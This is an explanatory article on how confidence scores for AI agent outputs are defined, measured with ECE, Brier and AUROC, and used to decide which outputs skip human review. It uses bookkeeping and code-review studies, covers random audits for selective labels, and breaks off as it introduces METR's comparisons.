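# Confidence Reports for AI Agent Outputs: What the Number Means and When It Can Decide Who Reviews

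## What a confidence report is and how it is scored

A confidence report is a record that accompanies the output of an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task with tools, such as a search function or an accounting system). It gives the probability of a named event and explains where that figure came from. The figure is usually a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole output. Organisations want these figures because people cannot check everything an agent produces. If the figures are trustworthy, high-scoring outputs can skip human review and reviewers can focus on the rest.

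An agent might read an invoice from a web-hosting company, file it under "software subscriptions" and report 0.9. The 0.9 is the probability of some event, called the reported event, but the number alone doesn't specify which one. At least four reported events are in common use, and the same invoice can have a different probability under each.

### Four events behind one number

The output is *correct* if the category is the one the company's accounting rules prescribe, regardless of who reviews it. The *task succeeded* if the agent did everything the user asked for, which might also include attaching the purchase order. The output is *accepted without modification* if a designated reviewer approves the entry without changing it. It is *fit to release* if the company can let the entry take effect without human review, which depends on company policy and the consequences of a mistake.

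Suppose the agent could not distinguish this invoice from a hundred past ones, and that it gave each of those 0.9. Ninety had the correct category. On six of those ninety the agent left out the purchase order, which leaves 84 completed tasks. The reviewer changed twelve of the ninety correct entries, for example to reword a description, and accepted four of the ten wrong ones, so 78 + 4 = 82 entries went through unchanged. Nine of the 84 completed entries were above the company's limit for requiring a second signature, so 75 were fit to release.

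| Reported event | What settles it | Invoices out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is correct | The accounting rules | 90 |
| The task succeeded | The full request | 84 |
| The reviewer accepts it without modification | The reviewer's action | 82 |
| The output is fit to release | Company policy and the cost of errors | 75 |

A confidence of 0.9 exactly matches the share of entries that were correct, but it is fifteen points too high as a prediction of release for the same work. The totals also hide some of the disagreement between correctness and acceptance. The two totals in the table differ by only eight invoices, but the outcomes differ on sixteen, because the reviewer changed twelve correct entries and accepted four wrong ones.

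Acceptance has two advantages as the event that a confidence report predicts. First, ordinary work logs already record it. In the accounting system studied in *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026), for example, bookkeepers confirmed 71% of the model's entries unchanged. Second, it works for long outputs. It is hard to define "the prediction" and "its confidence" for open-ended text, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, but a reviewer either edits a memo or leaves it alone. The drawback is that the number then describes the reviewer as well as the output, so a careless reviewer makes an agent look good.

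Task success needs an equally careful definition. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) uses the record of an agent's run to estimate whether it did its job, which required defining success for each domain. In software repair, the agent must implement every requirement that the issue states or implies and break nothing else in the code. According to the paper, whether clean, well-documented code also counts depends on the setting, and the estimate should follow whichever definition applies. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) applies a strict definition to customer-service agents, counting partial completion or a skipped confirmation as a failure. An agent that refunds the right amount without the required confirmation therefore fails, though a reviewer who saw only the refund might well approve it. When an agent reports a number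 at every step, the number could refer to the step or to the whole job. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the whole job because many different steps can be right at any given point.

Commercial products tend to report correctness and leave the decision to release to the customer. Box (2026), a document-storage company, scores the fields its software extracts from documents and describes the scores as approximating the probability that the extraction is correct. Box suggests accepting a field at 0.90 or above, verifying it from 0.70 to 0.89 and reviewing it below 0.70. It adds that a score of 0.70 may be good enough for tagging documents in a content library but is too low for financial data from an invoice, so fitness to release depends on the use as well as on the probability of correctness.

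### Where the number comes from and what it decides

Four kinds of method produce these figures. A *model-native probability* is computed from the probabilities the model assigned to its own output tokens (word fragments), for instance by averaging them over the answer. *Post-hoc calibration* converts a raw score into the frequency with which past outputs with that score turned out well. The raw score may be a *self-rating*, a figure the model writes as text when asked how sure it is. A *consistency check* repeats a question, in the same or different wording, and treats agreement between the answers as a sign of reliability. *Conformal prediction* returns a set of candidate answers (a prediction set) built to contain an acceptable one at a chosen rate, so a set with only one answer indicates confidence. These methods can be combined. For example, Box collects several model responses, measures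 how consistent they are, and says it calibrates the result.

Routing means deciding where an output goes next. In its simplest form, the operator picks a threshold, releases every output that scores at or above it and sends the rest to a person. The share released is the automation rate. The operator should set the threshold according to the costs of an error and of a review, but what the threshold means depends on the score. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) points out that with a calibrated score, the threshold is a floor under the expected accuracy of the released outputs. If they all scored 0.9 or more, at least 90% of them should be good. That floor holds only for the event the score reports. In the invoice example, a threshold of 0.9 on correctness would release a hundred entries, and a reviewer would have changed eighteen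 of them.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated when stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the outputs given 0.8, about 80% turn out well. Write *Y* = 1 if the reported event happens, *Y* = 0 if it does not, and *c* for the stated number. The definition in Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, is then

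$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that the scorer uses.}$$

Calibration is a property of a group of confidence reports. One wrong invoice that got 0.9 is not evidence of bad calibration, but thirty wrong invoices out of a hundred that got 0.9 would be.

Many numbers labelled "confidence" fail this test, some because they are too low. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026), a system that extracts fields from account statements reported an average confidence of 0.781, while its accuracy on audit review was 1.00. The paper attributes the gap to deliberate caution. That may be a reasonable way to prioritise review, but anyone who took 0.781 to mean that about one field in five was wrong would have looked for errors that the auditors did not find.

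Discrimination is how well the score ranks good outputs above bad ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes calibration as knowing the average error rate and discrimination as knowing which particular answers are wrong. A scorer can have either property without the other, and the standard metrics are not equally sensitive to both.

### The three standard metrics

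Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The evaluator sorts *n* outputs into *M* bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin $B_m$ the evaluator compares the share of good outputs, acc, with the mean stated confidence, conf, and then averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

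An ECE of zero is best. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can affect the result enough to change which method scores best. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) raises a deeper objection, that ECE gives a gap of a given size the same weight at every confidence level. At a confidence of 0.55, an overstatement of 0.05 means 50% errors where the reader expected 45%. At 0.95, where outputs skip review, it means 10% errors where the reader expected 5%, twice as many.

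Suppose, as an extreme case, that a scorer gives each of 100 outputs a confidence of 0.9999, and one is wrong. The ECE is 0.9999 − 0.99 = 0.0099, which looks excellent. But a calibrated scorer would be wrong only once in 10,000 outputs at that confidence, so this one understates its error rate a hundredfold. The *calibrated size ratio* that Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose detects this problem. Each wrong output contributes 1/(1 − *c*), and each right one contributes 0. The average should be about 1 if the scorer is well calibrated, but here it is 100.

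The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the stated number and what happened:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster who wants the lowest expected score can do no better than state the true probability. The score responds to calibration and discrimination together, and a short piece of algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out step by step, pulls them apart. Group the outputs by stated number. Let group *k* contain a share $w_k$ of all outputs, with stated number $p_k$ and observed frequency $q_k$. A fraction $q_k$ of the group costs $(p_k-1)^2$ each and the rest cost $p_k^2$ each, so the average cost in the group is

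$$q_k(p_k-1)^2+(1-q_k)p_k^2=(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k).$$

The term $(p_k-q_k)^2$ is the penalty for stating the wrong number. The term $q_k(1-q_k)$ would remain even with the right number, because the group still mixes good outputs with bad. Averaged over all groups, that remainder equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate $\bar y$, the overall share of good outputs. The Brier score is therefore reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, where

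- reliability is the average penalty for wrong numbers, $\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$;
- resolution is the spread of the group frequencies, $\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2$;
- uncertainty is what the base rate alone contributes, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$.

Despite its name, the reliability term measures error, so lower is better. Resolution increases as the scorer separates outputs into groups whose outcomes differ, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so Brier scores from workloads with different base rates are not comparable. When scores vary within a bin, the identity holds only approximately, though *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a mismatch of only 0.003 to 0.006 for self-ratings. ECE measures the same gap as the reliability term, in absolute rather than squared form, and has no equivalent of resolution.

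AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual metric for discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn good output has a higher score than a randomly drawn bad one. AUROC is how often that bet wins, and Princeton's *Methodology* for agent evaluation counts a tie as half a win. An AUROC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score doesn't change AUROC.

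### Ten invoices, two scorers

A reviewer accepts seven of ten entries unchanged and edits the other three, so the base rate is 0.7. A *flat* scorer gives every entry 0.7. A *sorting* scorer gives 0.95 to each of the seven accepted entries and 0.85 to each of the three edited ones.

The flat scorer's ten entries all fall into one bin, where mean confidence and acceptance rate are both 0.7, so ECE is 0. The Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = (0.63 + 1.47)/10 = 0.21. All 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one accepted and one changed entry are ties, and each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 10.5/21 = 0.5.

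The sorting scorer's reports fall into two bins. The seven outputs it scored 0.95 were all correct and the three it scored 0.85 were all incorrect, so ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. The Brier score is (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.85²)/10 = (0.0175 + 2.1675)/10 = 0.2185. In all 21 pairs of one correct and one incorrect output, the correct output has the higher score.

| Metric | Flat scorer | Sorting scorer |
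|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.29 |
| Reliability (an error) | 0 | 0.2185 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2185 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The flat scorer has a much better ECE than the sorting scorer and a slightly better Brier score, but it doesn't help decide what to review, because a threshold releases either all ten entries (at 0.7 or below) or none (above 0.7). The sorting scorer with a threshold of 0.9 releases exactly the seven good entries and sends the other three to the reviewer.

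But someone has to know to set the threshold at 0.9. An operator who took the scores at face value might choose 0.8, which sounds cautious. All ten entries would then go out, and only 70% of them would be good, although the scores implied at least 85%.

An operator can use labelled past outputs to recalibrate the sorting scorer. Mapping 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0 brings its Brier score to zero without changing the ranking. Ten entries are too few to fit such a mapping in practice; real calibration sets are far larger, and the recalibrated numbers rarely reach 0 or 1. Recalibration can't do the same for the flat scorer, because no function can map the single value 0.7 to two different values. So when an operator has labels to recalibrate with, discrimination is harder to get than calibration.

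### The same split in real agents

Some real scorers behave much like the flat scorer. King and colleagues tested one on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks. Its score was the probability that a separate language model assigned to the agent's final action. Its ECE was 0.10, nearly as good as the 0.09 of their own best method, but its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The scores clustered around a mean of 0.69, close to the agents' 73% success rate, but were almost useless for telling successes from failures. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) used ECE to rank three kinds of confidence signal, but the values were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to distinguish from noise. The Brier decomposition did separate the signals, and agreement between repeated answers had more than twice the resolution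 of self-ratings.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents built on 15 models rate their confidence after each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer service tasks, but not on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

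When a confidence signal separates right from wrong answers poorly, a stricter limit on errors in the released outputs means withholding more correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* simulates a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, which it describes as typical of the literature, on a model that is wrong 25% of the time. Cutting the error rate among released answers to 5% requires withholding 52% of the correct ones. Of 100 answers, 75 of them correct, the system would release about 38 and hold about 39 correct ones for review, along with most of the wrong ones. The share of correct answers withheld falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95, far above what any method the paper found achieves on knowledge-heavy questions.

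Calibration still matters because not every operator has labelled outputs to recalibrate with. King and colleagues designed their method for that situation. On runs of the coding agent Claude Code, it ranked successes and failures worse than plain self-ratings from the same scoring model (AUROC 0.54 against 0.64) but was better calibrated (ECE 0.11 against 0.19). They also measured how useful each score was for deciding whether to accept or abstain, averaged over many levels of risk, with heavy penalties for confident failures. The better-calibrated score did better on this measure, 0.34 against 0.25. An operator who must set a threshold in advance and cannot recalibrate the scores can therefore benefit more from better calibration than from a somewhat better ranking.

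## Bookkeeping: predicting that a reviewer will confirm an entry unchanged

In the accounting system that Sinha and Pandey studied, the number attached to an entry is the probability that a bookkeeper will confirm it unchanged. A model proposes values for several fields of each transaction, including the transaction type, vendor, account and payment processor. A bookkeeper then confirms the entry or changes one or more fields, and the corrections go back into the model's training data.

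The study covers six months, from December 2025 to June 2026. It includes 541,621 review events from 483 reviewers working on the books of 1,184 businesses. Reviewers confirmed the entry in 71% of these events and corrected it in 29%.

### The predictor

The model that categorises transactions already gives each entry a confidence score. Sinha and Pandey trained a separate predictor on the review logs, with "confirmed" and "corrected" as the two labels. It consists of 300 small decision trees, each fitted to what the earlier trees got wrong, followed by isotonic regression, a form of post-hoc calibration that never reverses the order of the scores. The inputs are:

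- the categorising model's own confidence;
- past confirmation rates for the vendor, the category and the business;
- how unusual the amount is for that vendor;
- whether the model named a vendor, and whether it named an account.

The logs also contain the time between the model's prediction and the review, but Sinha and Pandey left it out. That interval is known only after a review has happened, and the predictor is meant to help decide whether to review at all. A predictor that used the interval would score well in a test on old data, but the interval would not be available in live use.

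They also dropped every reviewer-business pair in which the reviewer had never corrected anything. Such a reviewer may be working with a model that is always right, or may be clicking "confirm" without looking, and the labels are the same in both cases.

They held out a fifth of the data for testing and split by business, so that no business appeared in both the training and test data. This matters because bookkeeping categories vary from company to company. *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks* (2025) describes an earlier system that relied entirely on a company's own history, which limited its use for new customers. With a random split, a predictor could score well by memorising each client's habits. Splitting by business prevents that, but it also leaves one input without client-specific information, because an unseen business has no past confirmation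 rate and the predictor substitutes the average over all training data. The published results therefore apply to new clients, and the predictor might do better on clients it has seen for months.

On the held-out businesses, the predictor had an ECE of 0.037 and an AUROC of 0.845, compared with an AUROC of 0.662 for the categorising model's own confidence. Post-hoc calibration corrected the raw confidence values but raised their AUROC only to 0.672, so the predictor's better ranking must come from its additional inputs.

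*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) reserves the term "calibrated" for accounting confidence figures that have an independently evaluated prediction target, held-out cases, a calibration procedure and an estimate of the uncertainty in the calibration result. A model's self-rating or token probabilities do not qualify. Sinha and Pandey name their target, hold out whole businesses and describe their procedure, but they report the expected calibration error (ECE) without a margin of error.

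### What a 20% review budget catches

Sinha and Pandey then simulated routing on the held-out businesses. Reviewers would see the 20% of entries with the lowest predicted probability of confirmation, and the system would confirm the other 80% automatically. Bookkeepers had corrected 92.5% of the entries selected for review. The auto-confirmed entries contained 29.1% of all corrections. When raw confidence was used to select the 20% instead, that share was 36.3%.

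An operator would also want to know what share of the auto-confirmed entries a reviewer would have corrected, and this follows from the same percentages. Take 1,000 entries. Reviewers see 200 and correct 92.5% of them, which is 185. Those 185 are the 70.9% of corrections that the routing catches, so there are 185/0.709 ≈ 261 corrections in total. The remaining 76 are among the 800 auto-confirmed entries:

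$$\frac{261-185}{800}=\frac{76}{800}\approx 9.5\%$$

| How the system picks 200 of 1,000 entries for review | Corrections caught | Corrections missed | Share of all corrections missed | Share of auto-confirmed entries needing correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 52 | 209 | 80% | 26.1% |
| Lowest raw confidence | 166 | 95 | 36.3% | 11.8% |
| Lowest predicted probability of confirmation | 185 | 76 | 29.1% | 9.5% |
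| A perfect ranking | 200 | 61 | 23.4% | 7.6% |

Even a perfect ranking would miss 61 of the 261 errors, because reviewers check only 200 entries. Ranking by the predictor instead of raw confidence eliminates more than half of the avoidable misses.

The AUROC figures allow a rough check on these numbers. If the predictor ranked entries no better than chance within the reviewed group and within the auto-confirmed group, the counts in the table would imply an AUROC of 0.844, almost exactly the published 0.845. So the predictor seems to rank entries little better than chance within each group, and a second batch of 200 reviews would find only about 19 more corrections, compared with 185 in the first. But the same calculation for raw confidence gives about 0.80, far above the published 0.662. The table's counts and the published AUROC for raw confidence could both hold for the same entries only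 if raw confidence ranked the auto-confirmed ones mostly backwards. That would be strange, so the exact size of the predictor's advantage deserves some caution.

Sinha and Pandey attribute the advantage to calibration. That seems wrong for this experiment, because they send a fixed 20% of entries to review by rank. Any recalibration that kept the order of the scores would select the same entries, so the gain comes from discrimination. Calibration would help with estimating the 9.5% in advance from the scores alone. Even then, with an overall ECE of 0.037, the estimate for the auto-confirmed entries could be off by up to 0.037/0.8 ≈ 4.6 percentage points, about half of the 9.5%.

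### What the acceptance label gains and what it inherits

Bookkeepers produced the half a million labels in their ordinary work, without an annotation project, and they add new ones every day as long as they keep reviewing entries.

Acceptance also matches the decision that the company wants to automate. If a bookkeeper would have confirmed an entry unchanged, auto-confirming it has the same effect on the books. The 9.5% is the share of auto-confirmed entries for which skipping review changes the books. It excludes wrong entries that a reviewer would have approved, since review would not have fixed those either.

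On this platform, a change to any field makes the whole entry "corrected", so changing the payment processor counts as much as changing the account. If an entry had four fields and reviewers left each one alone 92% of the time, independently of the others, they would leave the whole entry alone only 0.92⁴ ≈ 72% of the time. A company that counted only changes to the account could have a much higher acceptance rate with the same model and reviewers. A confidence report based on acceptance therefore needs to specify which changes count.

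The label also depends on who reviews. Sinha and Pandey counted a reviewer's correction as surviving if no other reviewer later overturned it. They looked at pairings of a reviewer and a business in which the reviewer rarely revised their own decisions. In 1,211 of these pairings, 99.2% of corrections survived, but in another 577 only 5.2% did.

The two groups seem to have similar working habits. Sinha and Pandey scored them on review time, self-revision and consistency, and the group with 5.2% survival scored slightly higher, at 76.2 against 70.1. Experience did not explain the difference in survival either, since average survival stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% from a reviewer's first week with a client to beyond the sixteenth.

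When someone in the 5.2% group changes an entry, the training data record a model failure, even though a colleague will probably overturn the change. The effect on the predictor's overall accuracy is probably small, since survival across all reviewers was about 98.4%, which is possible only if this group made fewer than 2% of the corrections. But if one of these reviewers handles a client's books, that client would get a number that mostly reflects the reviewer's behavior. Survival is also an imperfect test, because a bad correction survives if nobody looks at it again, and because it doesn't check confirmations.

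Acceptance rates can change while the outputs stay the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested carbon-emission figures against tables in company reports. Requiring some participants to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor, with sceptics catching more errors than people who favoured automation. Bonus payments had no consistent effect. An operator who adds a mandatory "reason for change" box to the review screen could therefore see acceptance go up without any improvement in the model.

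Stanford GSB reports that in a study by Choi and Xie, senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept outputs even when the system had flagged them as uncertain. If reviewers can see the confidence figure, it can influence the verdict it is supposed to predict. A high number may make reviewers more likely to confirm an entry, which then makes the number look accurate.

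### Released entries get no label

Bookkeepers had reviewed every entry in Sinha and Pandey's data, so the researchers could count the 29.1% of corrections that routing would miss. A live system that auto-confirms 80% of entries can't provide that count, because nobody reviews the 800 entries it confirms out of every 1,000 or finds the 76 among them that need correction.

This also distorts the data the operator would later use to recalibrate. The true acceptance rate in the example is 73.9%. If the operator counts only reviewed entries, of which reviewers confirmed 15 out of 200, the rate appears to be 7.5%. If the operator counts every auto-confirmed entry as accepted, the rate appears to be 815 out of 1,000, or 81.5%, and the auto-confirmed entries appear to contain no errors. The inputs would also become less accurate, because a vendor's past confirmation rate would come only from entries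 that looked doubtful enough to review. A vendor with mostly routine invoices would start to look unreliable.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced it with the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would miss a hearing. In bookkeeping, by contrast, the labels come from the entries that the system holds back for review. In both cases, the data for evaluating a decision system come from the system that someone wants to change, a difficulty that D'Amour (2025) describes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

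Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on the visible labels can lead to the worst result the model allows. Their proof uses a small example, retold here with loans. A lender has new and returning applicants, all of whom would repay, and nine in ten are new. The lender's model has one adjustable weight, which can't be negative. Raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for returning applicants and lowers it for new ones. If the lender could see every outcome, the best weight would be zero. But it accepts only returning applicants, who all repay, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum and gives new applicants the lowest possible score. This happens in a single round of retraining, without any change in the applicants. The model is deliberately crude, so the example shows that this can happen,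 but not how often it does.

Ordinary monitoring can also miss the damage. Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, studied a system that keeps recalibrating its prediction sets on the outcomes it observes, when its choice of action determines which outcomes it observes. Average coverage on the observed outcomes stayed on target. But in one example, for an action whose probability of being chosen sometimes fell to one in a thousand, sets meant to cover 90% of the action's outcomes covered only about 42%.

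Reweighting the data so that rarely reviewed kinds of entry count for more doesn't work with a hard cut, because entries above the cut are never reviewed and there are no reviewed examples to give more weight to. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. They propose filling in some of the missing labels where experts have been consistent. In bookkeeping that would mean assuming, for example, that reviewers who have always confirmed a certain monthly subscription would still do so. The assumption may be reasonable, but without new reviews the operator can't tell when it stops being true.

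### Random audits

The more direct fix is to give every entry some chance of review. The system still sends the lowest-scoring 20% to reviewers, but it also picks some of the other entries at random, with a probability that the operator sets in advance and records. Each randomly picked entry then represents similar entries that nobody checked.

With a 5% audit rate, reviewers would see about 40 of the 800 entries that would otherwise have skipped review, and would correct 3.8 of them on average. Each correction counts as 1/0.05 = 20, which gives an estimate of 76 missed corrections. Adding the 185 from the ordinary review gives 261, the correct total. The automation rate falls only from 80% to 76%.

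The predictor's own scores can make the estimate more precise. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a method that starts from a prediction for every case and uses the audits to correct it. Let *Y* be 1 if a reviewer would correct entry *i* and 0 otherwise, let $\hat m_i$ be the predicted probability of that, let $\varphi_i$ be the chance that the entry gets a review, and let $R_i$ be 1 if it does. The estimated correction rate over *n* entries is

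$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m_i+\frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat m_i)\right].$$

For an entry without a review, the formula uses only the prediction. For an audited entry, it adds the prediction's error, scaled up to cover the similar entries that the audit skipped. On average, these corrections cancel the prediction errors, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is bad. A good predictor makes the estimate less noisy. The method requires random selection at the stated probabilities. If reviewers choose which entries to audit, or skip the tedious ones, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The paper recommends such audits over a panel of AI judges as the default wherever there is a budget for human review.

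Qiao and colleagues use the same weighting to correct their prediction sets. The weighting requires every action to have some minimum probability, and the lower that minimum, the more data the method needs. In their experiments a minimum of 1% worked reasonably well, though they don't offer it as a general rule.

Tax authorities have faced this trade-off for much longer. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the US Internal Revenue Service, which wants to audit the returns most likely to be wrong but also has to estimate underreporting across all taxpayers. They simulated different ways of choosing 600 returns a year, using audit records from 2006 to 2014:

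| How the simulation chose returns | Average error of the population estimate (bias) | Spread between runs (standard deviation) | Underreported tax found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk only | 16.4% | 8.8% | $43.6 million |
| Mostly highest risk, 10% at random | 6.1% | 7.5% | $41.3 million |
| Random, with higher odds for riskier returns, then weighted | 0.4% | 31.0% | $41.5 million |

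Choosing a small share of audits at random removed more than half of the bias with little loss of revenue. Weighting by selection probability removed almost all of it but made individual estimates much noisier. If an operator has few audits, an unbiased estimate for a given month could therefore be further off than a biased one. The usual remedy is to pool audits over a longer period.

How many audits are enough depends on the precision the operator wants. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Digital Inventory of Cultural Heritage & Traditional Knowledge* (2026), a design for an Indonesian digital library, sends a random sample of published entries to human reviewers, with higher odds for low-confidence decisions and sensitive categories. It uses the standard formula for sample size,

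$$n\ge \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where *p* is the expected error rate, ε is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate the bookkeeping system's 9.5% to within two points, the operator needs about 826 audits, or roughly 21 weeks at 40 a week. Without a prior guess at the error rate, the safe choice is *p* = 0.5, which gives 2,401.

e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes a US court order that required the defendants to sample the documents their keyword search had not selected, to estimate how many relevant ones it had missed. For 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, the sample needed about 2,400 documents, almost the same figure as above.

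Checking calibration takes more labels than checking an error rate. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that no method can check calibration reliably without labels, however capable the model doing the checking. Miscalibration as large as the error rate itself becomes detectable only when the number of labels times the error rate reaches about one. For the 9.5% in the bookkeeping example, that is only about 11 audits, but if the system improved until 0.5% of auto-confirmed entries needed correction, it would be about 200. Measuring calibration with useful precision takes far more labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Wang calculates that 14,042 labelled answers are enough to measure accuracy to within about 0.006, but calibration error only to within about 0.028.

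Random audits fix the biased sample, but the results still depend on the reviewers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that annotators who saw a model's suggested labels shifted their own towards them, so the model scored better against the assisted labels than against independent ones. Audit reviewers could avoid some of this influence by categorising the transaction before they see the model's entry, but the audit would then no longer measure whether reviewers accept entries in ordinary work.

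An operator who also wants to know how accurate the entries are needs more than one verdict per entry. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a single verdict from a reviewer of unknown reliability does not, in general, determine the outputs' accuracy. If experts establish the right answer for some of the audited entries, the operator can estimate the share of correct entries that reviewers accept (*s*) and the share of wrong entries that they accept (*f*). If reviewers accept a share *a* of all entries, the estimated accuracy is (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). For the hundred web-hosting invoices in the opening example, reviewers accepted 78 of 90 correct entries and 4 of 10 wrong ones, so *s* = 0.867, *f* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.82. The formula gives 0.42/0.467 = 0.9, which is the true share of correct entries.

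## Code changes and clinical drafts: acceptance compared with correctness

Reviewers can reject correct work and approve incorrect work. Open-source maintainers reject much of the agent-written code that passes its tests, and doctors in one simulation sent patients AI-drafted replies that contained dangerous errors. A confidence report that predicts acceptance would therefore tend to understate how often the code works and could overstate how often the replies are correct.

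### How often projects merge agents' code

A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone in charge of the project can merge into the code or close. GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, records the outcome and any revisions. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with the coding agent Claude Code between February and April 2025, and compared them with 567 that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without it.

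| Outcome | With Claude Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 567 | 567 |
| Merged | 475 (83.8%) | 516 (91.0%) |
| Merged as a single commit | 261 (46.0%) | 302 (53.3%) |

A commit is one saved set of changes, so a single commit means that nobody added anything after the first submission. This is the study's closest measure of acceptance without modification. Watanabe and colleagues report that 54.9% of merged requests had a single commit, but a confidence report has to cover everything the agent submits, and those 261 requests are 46% of the 567 submitted. A report of 0.84 could therefore be well calibrated for eventual merging and still be 38 points too high for acceptance without modification. Requests made without Claude Code show the same drop between the two measures, so the gap reflects how software teams work more than any weakness of agents.

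Projects merged the other 214 Claude Code requests after revisions. In 102 of them, the revisions included a bug fix, so the first version had not fully worked. The remaining 112 had only other changes, such as better documentation, tidier structure or a new version number, and many of those may have worked from the start. Claude co-wrote revisions in 88 of the 214, so a definition of "accepted without modification" should say whether a fix by the agent counts as a modification. It should count if the number is used to decide whether anyone looks at the first version.

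Later studies found large differences between agents. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, examined 9,428 agent pull requests to popular Python projects, which merged 77% of them. The rate was 90% for OpenAI Codex and 38% for Devin, another coding agent. When they compared 2,275 merged agent requests with 2,275 merged human ones, the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human changes, or less often. That comparison covers only merged code, so it can't show whether the rejected code was worse.

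### Who did the accepting

Merge rates probably vary partly with who makes the decision. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter had merged 77.5% of the merged agent requests and 57.6% of the merged human ones. When an agent works through its user's account, the submitter is the person who asked for the change. That person's approval is good evidence that they got what they wanted, but it isn't an independent check for errors.

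Yoshioka and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separated merged from unmerged agent requests with an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.845 for the bookkeeping predictor. But the model's inputs include reviewers' comments and whether the submitter also closed the request. These two inputs, like the review time that Sinha and Pandey left out, are not available when an operator has to decide what to review.

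Acceptance can also be easy to predict from things that have little to do with the output. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,329 suggestions shown in developers' editors at a large technology company. The paper's model predicted acceptance before the developer saw the suggestion, with 92% accuracy on a balanced test set. Its most important inputs were the editor version and the developer's past acceptance rate. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older editor versions, which generally ran older AI models.

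Projects sometimes merge code with known kinds of weakness too. *AI builds, We Analyze* (Ghammam and Almukhtar, 2026) covers 387 agent requests that changed build files, which tell a computer how to assemble a program. Developers merged 61.4% of them, mostly without edits. An automated scan found that the agents had introduced 364 problems in 66 of the 945 files, including 97 loosely specified software versions and five passwords or other credentials written directly into the files. The scan flags warning signs rather than proven faults, and the paper gives only an overall merge rate, so it doesn't show how many of the problems were merged.

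### Passing the tests and passing review

Comparing acceptance with correctness directly requires a separate judgment of each for the same output. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made two such comparisons for code, using automated tests to measure correctness.

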